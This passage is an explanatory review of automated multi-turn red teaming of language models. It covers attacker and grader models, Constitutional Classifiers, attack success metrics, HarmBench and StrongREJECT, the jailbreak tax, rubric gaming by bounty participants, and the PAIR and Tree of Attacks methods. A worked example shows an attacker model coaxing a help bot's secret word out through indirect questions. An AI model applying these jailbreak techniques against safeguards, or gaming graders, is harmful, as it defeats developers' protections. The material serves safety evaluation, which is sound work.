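# Automated multi-turn red teaming: attack generation, coverage and rubric gaming

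## Background: attackers, targets and graders

In red teaming, people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. For a language model, this mostly means trying to get it to produce text that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Automated red teaming uses a second language model to carry out the attacks, since it can write and revise thousands of long conversations, and a program to judge whether they succeed. This saves labour, but any such program makes mistakes, and an attacker that searches for high scores will tend to find those mistakes.

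### One test, with harmless contents

Suppose a developer has decided that its assistant must never explain how to fold a paper crane. (Real tests cover subjects such as chemical weapons, but the steps are the same.) The tester gives a *goal*, here to obtain usable folding instructions, to the *attacker model*, the language model that writes the attacks. The attacker model writes an opening message, perhaps a question about the history of origami. That message goes to the *target*, which is the assistant under test together with any safeguards around it. The attacker model uses the target's reply to write the next message, and the exchange continues for as many rounds as the tester allows.

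The *grader* then takes the forbidden question and the target's output and returns a score. It is a program, usually a language model prompted with instructions for judging. Many graders use a *rubric*, a list of topics that a full answer would contain. For a question about folding an origami bird, the rubric might list the square base, the petal folds and the reverse fold that makes the neck. Some pipelines also send the score back to the attacker model to guide its next attempt.

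The score only approximates what the tester cares about, which is whether the output was a *useful compromise*, one that would help a person fold a crane about as much as an unguarded model's answer would. Testers get unguarded answers for comparison from a *helpful-only model*, which its developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A rambling reply that mentions petal folds and necks may still get a *false pass*, scoring well even though nobody could fold anything from it.

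The crane test is a *multi-turn attack* because it spreads over several messages in one conversation, whereas a *single-turn attack* puts everything into one message. Multi-turn attacks can start innocently and escalate gradually, so the early messages don't have to look like requests for anything forbidden.

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a *universal jailbreak* as a single prompting strategy that reliably gets highly detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because dangerous scientific work has many steps and a novice cannot check the answers, so the help has to be reliable and specific, and it has to cover nearly every step.

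### From hand-written to generated attacks

At first people wrote the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers, who tried to make Anthropic's models say something harmful. Most conversations ran for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, so the same person was both attacker and grader. By these self-ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

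Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 transcripts that attackers had rated themselves, and the raters agreed poorly. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they collapsed the scale to yes or no. People therefore disagreed about what counts as a successful attack before automated graders were introduced.

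The manual method had other problems. Around 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Because workers were paid per task, some earned good money by reusing one template and changing a word each time. Anthropic staff who attacked the models informally found a class of role-play attacks that the dataset lacks. Ganguli and colleagues also concede that manual work on this scale is expensive and possibly slow.

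Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, seven months before the best-known manual study came out. Hand-written test sets are older than both. Their stated reason for automating was that human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and diversity of test cases. In their pipeline, an attacker model draws a message $x$ from a distribution $p_r(x)$, the target draws a reply $y$ from $p_t(y \mid x)$, and a classifier $r(x, y)$ predicts whether the reply is harmful. The classifier can be as simple as a few lines of code that search for leaked social security numbers.

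Perez and colleagues tested this setup on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was the same underlying model, and the grader was a much smaller model trained on labelled conversations. The attacker wrote half a million questions, and the grader flagged the chatbot's replies to 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, as offensive. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the grader's output as the reward. In the most aggressive setting, the share of replies flagged as offensive rose above 40%, but the attacker mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

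They also ran whole conversations of up to eight messages a side. The attacker model conditions each message on everything so far, $p_r(x_i \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})$, and the single-turn attack is the case $i = 1$. With every adversarial method they tried, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely. A test that stops after the first message misses those failures. When the grader produces many false positives, Perez and colleagues advise treating the replies it flags as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider false negatives the worse problem, because a missed failure stays hidden.

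### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are a safeguard that Anthropic built around its Claude models. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the user's input and can block it, and another reads the model's output as it streams and can cut it off. Both are fine-tuned language models, trained largely on synthetic data. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and restricted kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account, gives mustard recipes as an example of permitted content and mustard gas recipes as an example of restricted content. The researchers had a helpful-only model write questions and answers across all the categories, then translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. At every token, the output classifier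 uses the text so far to estimate how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply once the estimate crosses a threshold. Adding synthetic data from the permitted categories improved robustness by over 40%, probably because it taught the classifiers to distinguish ordinary chemistry from the restricted kind.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the output in the context of its input while the model is still writing. The 2025 output classifier was given only the reply, and some replies look harmless until they are read next to the question. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the final version first screens every exchange with a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it reuses the target model's internal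 activations. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the decision is then based on a weighted combination of the two scores. In a month's trial on production traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of queries and used roughly a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone.

### Success per attempt and per goal

An *attack success rate* is a fraction, and its meaning depends on the denominator. Say a tester has ten forbidden paper-folding questions and makes 100 attempts at each, and the grader counts 20 successes. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per goal is 100% if every question had at least one success, but 10% if all 20 successes were on the same question. More attempts can raise the per-goal rate even if the per-attempt rate stays the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then at least one of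 $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$, which is about 63% for $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$. Real attempts are not independent, and questions differ a lot in difficulty. In the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran on a prototype, more than 30 reports contained at least half the detail of an unguarded answer to the easiest of ten questions, but only four did so for the hardest.

The published figures for Constitutional Classifiers include both kinds of rate. Anthropic reports that synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded on 86% of attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no classifiers and 4.4% with them. In February 2025 the company also opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight forbidden questions as the goals. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and four of them got through all eight questions, so the success rate per goal was 100%.

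An attacker who succeeds on every goal has not necessarily found a universal jailbreak, because they can use a different trick for each question. Of those four participants, Anthropic credited one with a universal jailbreak and called another's borderline. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's criteria.

Cunningham and colleagues define a *high-risk vulnerability* as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. Red teaming found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to their version of the older two-classifier design, or about 0.019 per thousand, and four of the 13 answered all eight questions at that level. The final 2026 system had a lower rate, with one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and no attack answered all eight questions at that level.

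A count of zero jailbreaks also depends on who searched, so it seems to reflect the search as much as the target. For an intermediate version of the system, the bounty participants found no jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Training data and measurement

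Definitions of red teaming differ on whether it includes fixing the model. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes the purpose of red teaming as identifying weaknesses, while Ganguli and colleagues also include updating the model so that it stops producing the harmful outputs. A pipeline can measure how robust a target is or produce examples for training a safeguard, and a grading error causes different problems in each case.

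Sharma and colleagues used their automated attacker to generate training data. Their evidence of robustness came from the human bounty and a separate collection of synthetic jailbreak prompts. At first, many attacks that the pipeline marked as successful did not elicit an answer to the forbidden question. Training classifiers on these false passes only added noise and lowered performance on their automated evaluations. Training on everything that passed the first checks also made the classifiers refuse too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues then used a stricter grader, which compared each output with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and kept only the attacks with enough overlap. They also added a roughly equal number of benign questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

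Sharma and colleagues left the pipeline's data out of training for the later classifiers, the ones behind the 4.4% figure, because its "benign" questions were too close to the forbidden categories. That figure is therefore not evidence that automated red teaming made the classifiers stronger. They did train the bounty prototype on such data, and they report that it helped.

When grades are used only for measurement, a grading error misleads whoever reads the result but doesn't change the safeguard. Even a small error rate can mislead them when real successes are rare. Suppose 0.5% of attempts on the crane question truly succeed, and the grader marks 1% of the failures as successes. The tester will report a success rate of about 1.5%, and two thirds of the reported successes will be false. If the same transcripts go into a training set, two thirds of the supposed jailbreaks will be mislabelled.

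Missing a successful attack matters more for measurement than for training. It removes one example from a training set, but it makes a target look safer than it is. During the public demo, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected participants had submitted again.

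Nobody was trying to cause any of these mistakes. In the bug bounty, participants had a reason to cause them because payment depended on the rubric score, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers' weaknesses. This is *rubric gaming*, which means raising the grader's score without a matching gain in useful compromise. It was done there by human bounty hunters, a few of whom used language models to help, rather than by the automated pipeline.

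## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate means little unless the tester says what the grader counted as a success. Some graders only check that the target didn't refuse, while others estimate whether the output would help someone carry out the forbidden task. The same transcript can easily pass the first check and fail the second.

### Five standards

Suppose the developer in the earlier paper crane example now forbids folding instructions for every kind of origami bird. The attacker wants an answer to "How do I fold a paper crane?" Each output in this table meets the standard on its own row, and the first four fail the standard on the next row.

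| Standard | An output that meets it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The target did not refuse | "Paper cranes, what a lovely thing to ask about! Let's begin," and then some chat about patience | Any folding instructions |
| The output contains restricted content | Complete instructions for folding a paper swan | The crane |
| It answers the question asked | "Make a bird base from a square, thin the two points, bend them up for the neck and tail, and pull down the wings" | How to make a bird base, which an unguarded model would have explained |
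| It is as detailed as an unguarded answer | Twenty steps that cover every fold, two of them in the wrong order | A crane at the end, since a beginner gets stuck and can't tell why |
| It would help a real non-expert | Twenty correct steps, from which someone who has never folded paper makes a crane | Nothing, unless a search engine would have done as well |

The standards aren't perfectly nested. A target can open with a refusal and then give full instructions, and a grader that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will wrongly count the attack as a failure. A short, correct answer may help someone experienced at origami more than a twenty-step answer that contains a mistake. An output can also match the unguarded model's answer without helping anyone, because that model may be unable to give correct instructions for folding a crane.

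The stricter standards are also much harder to check. A few lines of code can detect most refusals, but judging whether origami instructions work requires someone who knows origami, and testers won't try out instructions for a chemical weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that even human graders struggle to judge dangerous answers without a lot of expertise. They add that without an unguarded model for comparison, a tester cannot tell how much the jailbreak contributed to a bad answer. In practice, testers measure one of the easier standards and then argue that the result is evidence about the last one.

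### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two benchmarks from February 2024 tried to replace the ad hoc definitions of success in earlier jailbreak papers, but they differed on whether the quality of an answer should count.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. For a behaviour $y$, the attack method writes test cases $x_1, \ldots, x_N$. The target $f$ replies to each with $T$ tokens of text, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the average:

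$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Mazeika and colleagues' classifier counts an attack as successful if the target exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to. Code that doesn't run still counts, and so would instructions for folding a paper crane that don't produce one. They chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its competence. It is reasonable for comparing how well models refuse, but much less useful for judging how dangerous their answers are.

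Mazeika and colleagues count competence only for copyrighted text, where a separate classifier checks whether the target reproduced the passage. On those behaviours the success rate rose for the largest models, and they suspect that the smaller ones couldn't recite the text. For the other behaviours they found no link between a model's size and its robustness within a model family.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the graders on random harmless paragraphs, harmful text about an unrelated behaviour, and replies that begin with a refusal and then comply. In the paper crane example, a grader should reject an essay about gardening or instructions for a paper swan, but accept crane instructions that follow an apology. Many graders from earlier work were unreliable on these simple cases. With graders that match strings, changing the number of tokens the target generates could move the success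 rate by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512.

The target models in that comparison are now several generations old, but the definition is still in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), for example, presents HarmBench as a standardized benchmark for whether models refuse under attack.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, started from the suspicion that many reported successes were empty. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating questions into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own grader is a prompted language model that first decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. It gives both ratings on a scale from 1 to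 5, which it then rescales to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer about folding a crane that is rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores $(0.75 + 1)/2$, or about 0.88. The cheerful reply that never gets to the folding steps would score close to 0, although a grader that only checks for refusals would give it full marks.

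To compare graders with people, Souly and colleagues hired five labellers to rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating of each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of jailbreak methods had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who used it to pick the best jailbreak would tend to pick one of the worse ones. The StrongREJECT grader overestimated success by only 0.01, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The HarmBench classifier did about as well (0.01 and 0.82) even though it ignores correctness, perhaps because most of the large errors came from empty replies, which both graders reject.

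StrongREJECT still doesn't check whether an answer is true. An answer with twenty confident steps, two of them in the wrong order, would probably score highly. Its questions also don't test whether the target tells a novice anything they couldn't find themselves, because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That makes the replies easy to grade and safe to publish. To see how much was already available online, a member of Mazeika's team spent ten minutes on Google searches for 20 randomly chosen behaviours from each of three sets. The searches found what was needed for 55% and 50% of the behaviours from two older datasets, and for 0% of the HarmBench behaviours that come with their own background text.

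### Building a rubric from unguarded answers

For the Constitutional Classifiers tests, Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how an output compares in detail with what the model would have written without safeguards. A separate rubric for each question makes this possible, and language models do nearly all the work:

1. A helpful-only model answers the forbidden question five times. The question is in its plain form, without any jailbreak.
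2. A prompted language model reads each answer and lists its key phrases, grouped by topic. An answer typically contains between 8 and 18 topics.
3. Another prompt merges the five lists into one rubric. It keeps the topics that most of the answers share and drops nearly all of those that appear in only one or two.
4. The testers compute how many of the rubric's topics each unguarded answer covers, and call the average $\alpha$.

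In a crane rubric, "bird base" and "crane base" would go into one group because they name the same thing, and an output that mentions either or both gets one point. Different kinds of measurement go into separate groups, so the paper's size and thickness would be worth a point each. The prompts leave out words that already appear in the question, so "paper" and "crane" get no points. They also leave out words that might appear in a refusal, and most general knowledge and safety advice.

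The average $\alpha$ is needed because unguarded answers vary. For example, only some might recommend a paper size. Sharma and colleagues found that most unguarded answers cover about two thirds of the merged rubric, so a perfect score would be an unfair baseline.

### Grading an output

Grading starts with decoding, since an attacker may ask for the answer in French or in a cipher. A language model reads the attacker's prompt, judges whether the output is likely to be translated or encoded, and writes instructions for decoding it. A second call applies those instructions to the output. The prompts state that the decoder must not add, remove or correct anything. Otherwise it could repair a garbled reply and credit the target with instructions it never produced.

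Another language model then marks each rubric topic as present or absent. It accepts synonyms and is instructed to ignore any text in the output that asks for a high score. If the right keywords appear in an answer that makes no sense, it is instructed to count them anyway and mention the incoherence in its explanation. The score therefore measures which topics came up, not whether the output put them together correctly. Every topic has equal weight, so an answer that is useless because it omits the petal fold loses no more points than one that omits the size of the paper.

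In the automated evaluation, a final judge receives the original question, the output, the topic count and the minimum count required, and decides whether the output materially answers the question. Sharma and colleagues found that the pipeline marked fewer harmless outputs as harmful when this decision was separate from the counting. A separate classifier removes refusals. The bug bounty did not use the final judge.

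### Two thresholds

The required number of topics also differed between the two tests. Writing $\lceil x \rceil$ for $x$ rounded up to a whole number, the minimums were

$$\text{bounty: } \left\lceil \frac{\alpha}{2} \right\rceil \qquad\qquad \text{automated evaluation: } \max\!\left(2, \left\lceil \frac{\alpha}{4} \right\rceil\right)$$

Suppose the crane rubric has 12 topics and the unguarded answers cover 8 of them on average, so $\alpha = 8$. An output then needs 4 topics (a third of the rubric) to count in the bounty and 2 (a sixth) to count in the automated evaluation. The floor of 2 only matters when $\alpha$ is 4 or less, because a quarter of $\alpha$ would then round up to just 1.

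The automated evaluation required fewer topics than the bounty, but it also had a final judge. An output that explains the bird base and the petal fold has enough topics for the automated evaluation, though the final judge may still reject it. In the bounty, it would fail for having too few topics. A long essay on the history of origami that happens to mention 4 topics would pass in the bounty, where no judge checks whether it explains how to fold a crane, and some participants exploited this. Success means something different in each test, so the two success rates shouldn't go side by side in a chart.

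The choice of threshold changes the result for the same submissions. Participants in the bounty submitted 113 reports, each describing an attempt to get answers to ten questions with one strategy. When Sharma and colleagues required half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When they required similar detail to the unguarded model's answer, no report succeeded on more than five.

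The denominator is a further complication, because a prompt can fail even on a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on a helpful-only model, and only about 16% reached the half-detail threshold, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The figure was about 14% with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers, which is a large fall, but from a baseline of 16% rather than 100%.

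Before measuring the 86% and 4.4% figures, Sharma and colleagues removed every synthetic jailbreak prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This filter keeps attacks that garble their own question out of the denominator, so the 86% gives a better idea of how often ordinary safety training fails against attacks that still ask the intended question.

### Capability lost under attack

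An attack can get a model to answer the right question but make the answer worse. A model that has to write in a cipher or keep up an elaborate role may have less capacity left for the question. Souly and colleagues tested for this effect with 37 jailbreaks. They applied the jailbreaks to forbidden questions, which they gave to a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions, which they gave to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to cause the largest drops.

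Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the *jailbreak tax*. To measure it, they took questions with known answers, such as grade-school maths problems, and made models treat them as forbidden. They either instructed the model not to answer maths questions or fine-tuned it to refuse them. They also reworded the problems to be about bombs and other sinister subjects, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. To check that the strange wording wasn't causing the errors, they made another version about unicorns and magic potions.

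They define the tax as

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and JailUtil is the share of correct answers among the jailbroken replies that aren't refusals. If a model normally gets 90% right and its jailbroken replies are right 45% of the time, the tax is 50%. Leaving out the refusals keeps the tax separate from the success rate. An attack that rarely works, but gets perfectly normal answers when it does, has a tax of zero.

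The largest drop in accuracy in these tests came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the prompt until another judges that the target has complied. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school maths by about 91%. A direct counter-instruction in the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, and an attack that fills the prompt with example dialogues reduced it only a little, so the loss comes from particular attacks and not from the refusal training. An attack's success rate did not predict the loss either. On the sinister maths problems, several attacks got past Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training, two of them in over 99% of cases, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

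PAIR is hard to place in a single ranking of attacks, because Souly and colleagues found it to be one of the most effective they tested. The two results are compatible if PAIR produces specific, convincing text that is often wrong. A grader can check a maths problem against its one right answer, but StrongREJECT does not score correctness. Rewriting may also damage a maths problem more than an open-ended question, although Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model not to change the question itself.

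Cunningham and colleagues measured how much capability a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, lost under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the output. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative losses of about 56% and 34%. Random guessing gets about 25% because each question has four options, so the first attack left the model with very little of its scientific ability. Cunningham and colleagues focused more on the gap between the two attacks, since it suggests that attackers can find others that reduce performance less.

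In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference seems to come from ciphers, which 19 of the jailbreaks used. The weaker model often couldn't decode the question, so it never started reasoning about it.

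In earlier tests by Nikolić and colleagues, the tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as for the smaller versions. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different model families and mostly different attacks, and Zhu and colleagues tried harder to get good answers. Zhu and colleagues' later result is more relevant for judging current models, and they advise developers not to count on jailbroken answers being poor.

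The 7.7% is an average over multiple-choice questions, though, and the loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology benchmark that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, where the model has to act over many steps, several of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Writing a long set of working instructions may be closer to the agentic task than to a multiple-choice exam.

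### From single answers to a finished task

None of these measurements shows whether a novice could complete the forbidden task. Sharma and colleagues relate the detail in the answers to the novice's chance of success with a simple model, in which a task has $N$ steps and the novice must get every one right. A step succeeds 95% of the time if its answer is about as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time with less than half.

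For the guarded system they assume that the attacker gets a detailed answer at any given step with probability 60%, and a half-detailed one with probability 40%. These numbers come from the most successful person in the bounty, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. The chance of succeeding at one step is then

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

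compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. The difference at one step is modest, but it compounds. Over 10 steps the chance of finishing is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, without safeguards and $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%, with them. Over 50 steps it is about 7.7% without safeguards and two in a million with them, a ratio of roughly 36,000. Sharma and colleagues drew random samples from the model instead of multiplying averages, and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps.

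They regard the 60% and 40% figures as generous to the attacker, because participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try again, the grader made mistakes in their favour, and the figures are for the best of more than a hundred people. They also describe the model as an illustration, not an estimate. This is the right way to read it, because nearly all of the enormous ratio comes from assuming the steps are independent.

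Suppose instead that the attacker has one method, with a 60% chance of getting detailed answers at all 50 steps and a 40% chance of getting half-detailed answers at all of them. The average quality of the answers is the same as before, but the chance of finishing is now $0.6 \times 0.95^{50} + 0.4 \times 0.5^{50}$, or about 4.6%, so the safeguards have reduced it by a factor of less than two. A universal jailbreak is close to this case, since by definition it works on nearly every question in the domain. The independence assumption is therefore weakest for the attacks that Sharma and colleagues worry about most.

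In the model, the novice also cannot recover from a mistake, although Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could often ask a follow-up question. If the novice can tell that a step has failed and gets one more attempt with the same odds, the chance of success per step rises to 99.75% without safeguards and about 94.7% with them. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 88% without safeguards and 6.6% with them, so the safeguards reduce it about 13-fold instead of 36,000-fold. How much the safeguards help therefore depends heavily on whether a novice can recognise a wrong answer, which neither the rubric nor the bounty measured.

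## How an attacker model writes and refines a multi-turn attack

In a *scripted* attack, the attacker model writes every message before the conversation starts. In an *adaptive* attack, it reads the target's last reply before it writes the next message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, put the difference in symbols. Let $x$ be the goal, $\pi$ a strategy (a persona to adopt, say, or an order of topics) and $G$ the attacker's way of turning these into messages. A scripted attack of $T$ messages needs only the goal and the strategy:

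$$(q_1, \ldots, q_T) \sim G(\pi, x)$$

An adaptive attack draws its messages one at a time:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t})$$

Here $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $e_{<t}$ is the grader's earlier scores. A grader can also score a scripted attack, but by then the messages are fixed.

Many attacks both plan ahead and adapt to the target's replies. Three of the five that Zhang and colleagues compare plan their messages in advance but rewrite a message if the target's reply goes badly for the attacker.

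### Outline first, then fill

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a shop's help bot will give away a secret word. The bot's instructions contain the word and forbid the bot to reveal it. The automated pipeline that Sharma and colleagues built for the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers paper would attack this bot with a script:

1. The pipeline picks a forbidden question. Sharma and colleagues took theirs from the synthetic data that they had already generated for training the classifiers.
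2. It gives a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asks for a new attack. The model first writes an outline of the whole conversation, divided into stages. For the help bot, the stages might be some talk about word games, a question about the rules of one game, and a request to play a round.
3. Further calls to the model fill in the outline, turning each stage into actual text. A stage can be a whole message or only part of one.
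4. The pipeline runs the finished attack on the target.
5. Helpful-only models, prompted as classifiers, check whether the output is a refusal and whether it is harmful under a specific definition. The attack succeeds only if the output is harmful and not a refusal.
6. Successful attacks go into a pool, and the pipeline can put samples from the pool into later prompts as examples to imitate.

Sharma and colleagues split the writing into two steps, outlining the attack and then filling in the outline, so that the attacks would be long and complex enough. This should help because a model that has to plan and write a long conversation in one go is likely to cut it short or lose track of the goal. With an outline, each call has a small job, so the attack can be made longer by adding stages, and the later stages still fit the earlier ones because they all come from the same plan. The model can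 also fill in the same outline several times to produce differently worded attacks.

A script doesn't adapt to the target's replies. If the help bot replies that it doesn't play games, the next message still asks it to play a round. This matters little when collecting training data, because the pipeline can discard failed scripts and write more. Even so, the successful scripts and the benign questions added to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the classifiers' training samples. The problem matters more when measuring how well a target resists attacks, because a script's failure is weak evidence that the target would resist an attacker who adapts.

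Scripts do have practical advantages: a tester can write thousands in parallel and run the same one against several targets to compare the results. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) classes existing multi-turn benchmarks as static because their conversations are fixed in advance. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Russinovich, Salem and Eldan argue that a fixed dataset is a poor fit for multi-turn attacks, since each message depends on the target model's last reply. They propose using an automated attacker as the benchmark instead.

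### What the pool does to variety

Reusing successes as examples should raise the success rate, but it also makes new attacks resemble old ones. A toy calculation gives an idea of how quickly. Suppose the pool starts with five role-play attacks and five translation attacks, and each new attack copies the technique of one example drawn at random. Role-play succeeds 20% of the time and translation 10%. If the pool holds $R$ role-play and $T$ translation attacks, the next attempt adds to $R$ with probability $0.2R/(R+T)$ and to $T$ with probability $0.1T/(R+T)$. Ignoring chance fluctuations, this gives

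$$\frac{dR}{dT} = \frac{2R}{T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{T^2}{5}$$

Role-play makes up about 80% of the pool when it holds 100 attacks and about 93% when it holds 1,000. A translation attempt is still half as likely to succeed as a role-play attempt, but the attacker has almost stopped trying translation. Even if the two techniques worked equally well, a few lucky early successes could give one of them a larger share of the pool, and nothing would correct the imbalance.

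The real pipeline has some protection against this narrowing because its prompts also describe techniques that haven't worked recently. A tester could add more by drawing examples evenly from each technique. The quality of the pool also depends on the grader, and in this pipeline many early responses graded as successes did not answer the forbidden question. Attackers whose weights change during training can narrow in a similar way, and *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several possible causes.

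### The adaptive loop

An adaptive attack repeats four steps. The attacker model proposes a message, the target replies, the grader scores the reply, and the attacker model revises. Say the help bot's secret word is "marmalade" and the grader scores from 1 to 10.

In the first round, the attacker model asks for the word. The bot declines and adds that it has promised to keep the word safe. The grader gives this a 1. The attacker model's prompt now contains its message, the reply, the score and an instruction to work out what went wrong before trying again. It concludes that the bot will talk about the word but won't say it, so in the second round it asks what sort of thing the word refers to. The bot answers that people spread it on toast, and the grader gives this a 5 because the answer is relevant but could also mean jam or butter. In the third round, the attacker model keeps the indirect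 approach and asks for a crossword clue. The bot replies, "orange preserve, nine letters, begins with M".

Whether the attack has now succeeded depends on the grader. A program that searches the output for "marmalade" finds nothing and lets the attack continue, although the clue is easy to solve. A language model that judges whether the output gives the secret away would probably award a 10. But if the bot had said the word was "lantern", a model without access to the bot's instructions might have counted that as a success too. The tester can prevent this error here by giving the grader the word, but most forbidden questions have no such answer key.

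An attack method can use the score to end the search, to select which attempts the attacker model builds on, or to give the attacker model a hint about what to change. The best-known methods use it quite differently.

### PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Of the attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) caused the largest loss of accuracy. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed it to revise a single message. The attacker model sees all its earlier attempts with the replies and scores, but the target gets each new message in a fresh conversation, so each attempt is a single-turn attack. In the marmalade example, the bot would have no record of the toast when the request for a crossword clue arrived.

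One such chain of attempts is a *stream*. Chao and colleagues run 30 streams per goal with at most three attempts in each, so PAIR calls the target at most 90 times. They chose many short streams because most successes came on the first or second attempt. Very long streams did worse, and beyond 50 attempts the attacker model tended to get stuck repeating itself. This suggests that much of PAIR's success comes from trying many different openings, and less from revision than its name implies.

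The attacker model's instructions somewhat affected how often PAIR succeeded. They include a request to explain how each new prompt improves on the last, and examples of possible attacks. With Vicuna, a small open model, as the target, PAIR succeeded on 93% of goals with the full instructions, 87% without the explanations and 76% without the examples. Without examples, the attacks seemed more direct and less creative.

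Chao and colleagues' grader marks each attempt only as a success or a failure, and the search ends at the first success. The attacker model therefore receives only failing scores, which don't show how close an attempt came, so it has to use the target model's reply to improve the next one.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR so that it explores several revisions at once. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has three settings: the number of revisions of each prompt ($b$), the number of prompts it keeps after each round ($w$) and the number of rounds ($d$). In outline:

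```
kept = [the goal, with an empty history]
repeat up to d times:
    candidates = []
    for each item in kept:
        the attacker reads its history and writes b new prompts
        add them to candidates, each with a copy of the history
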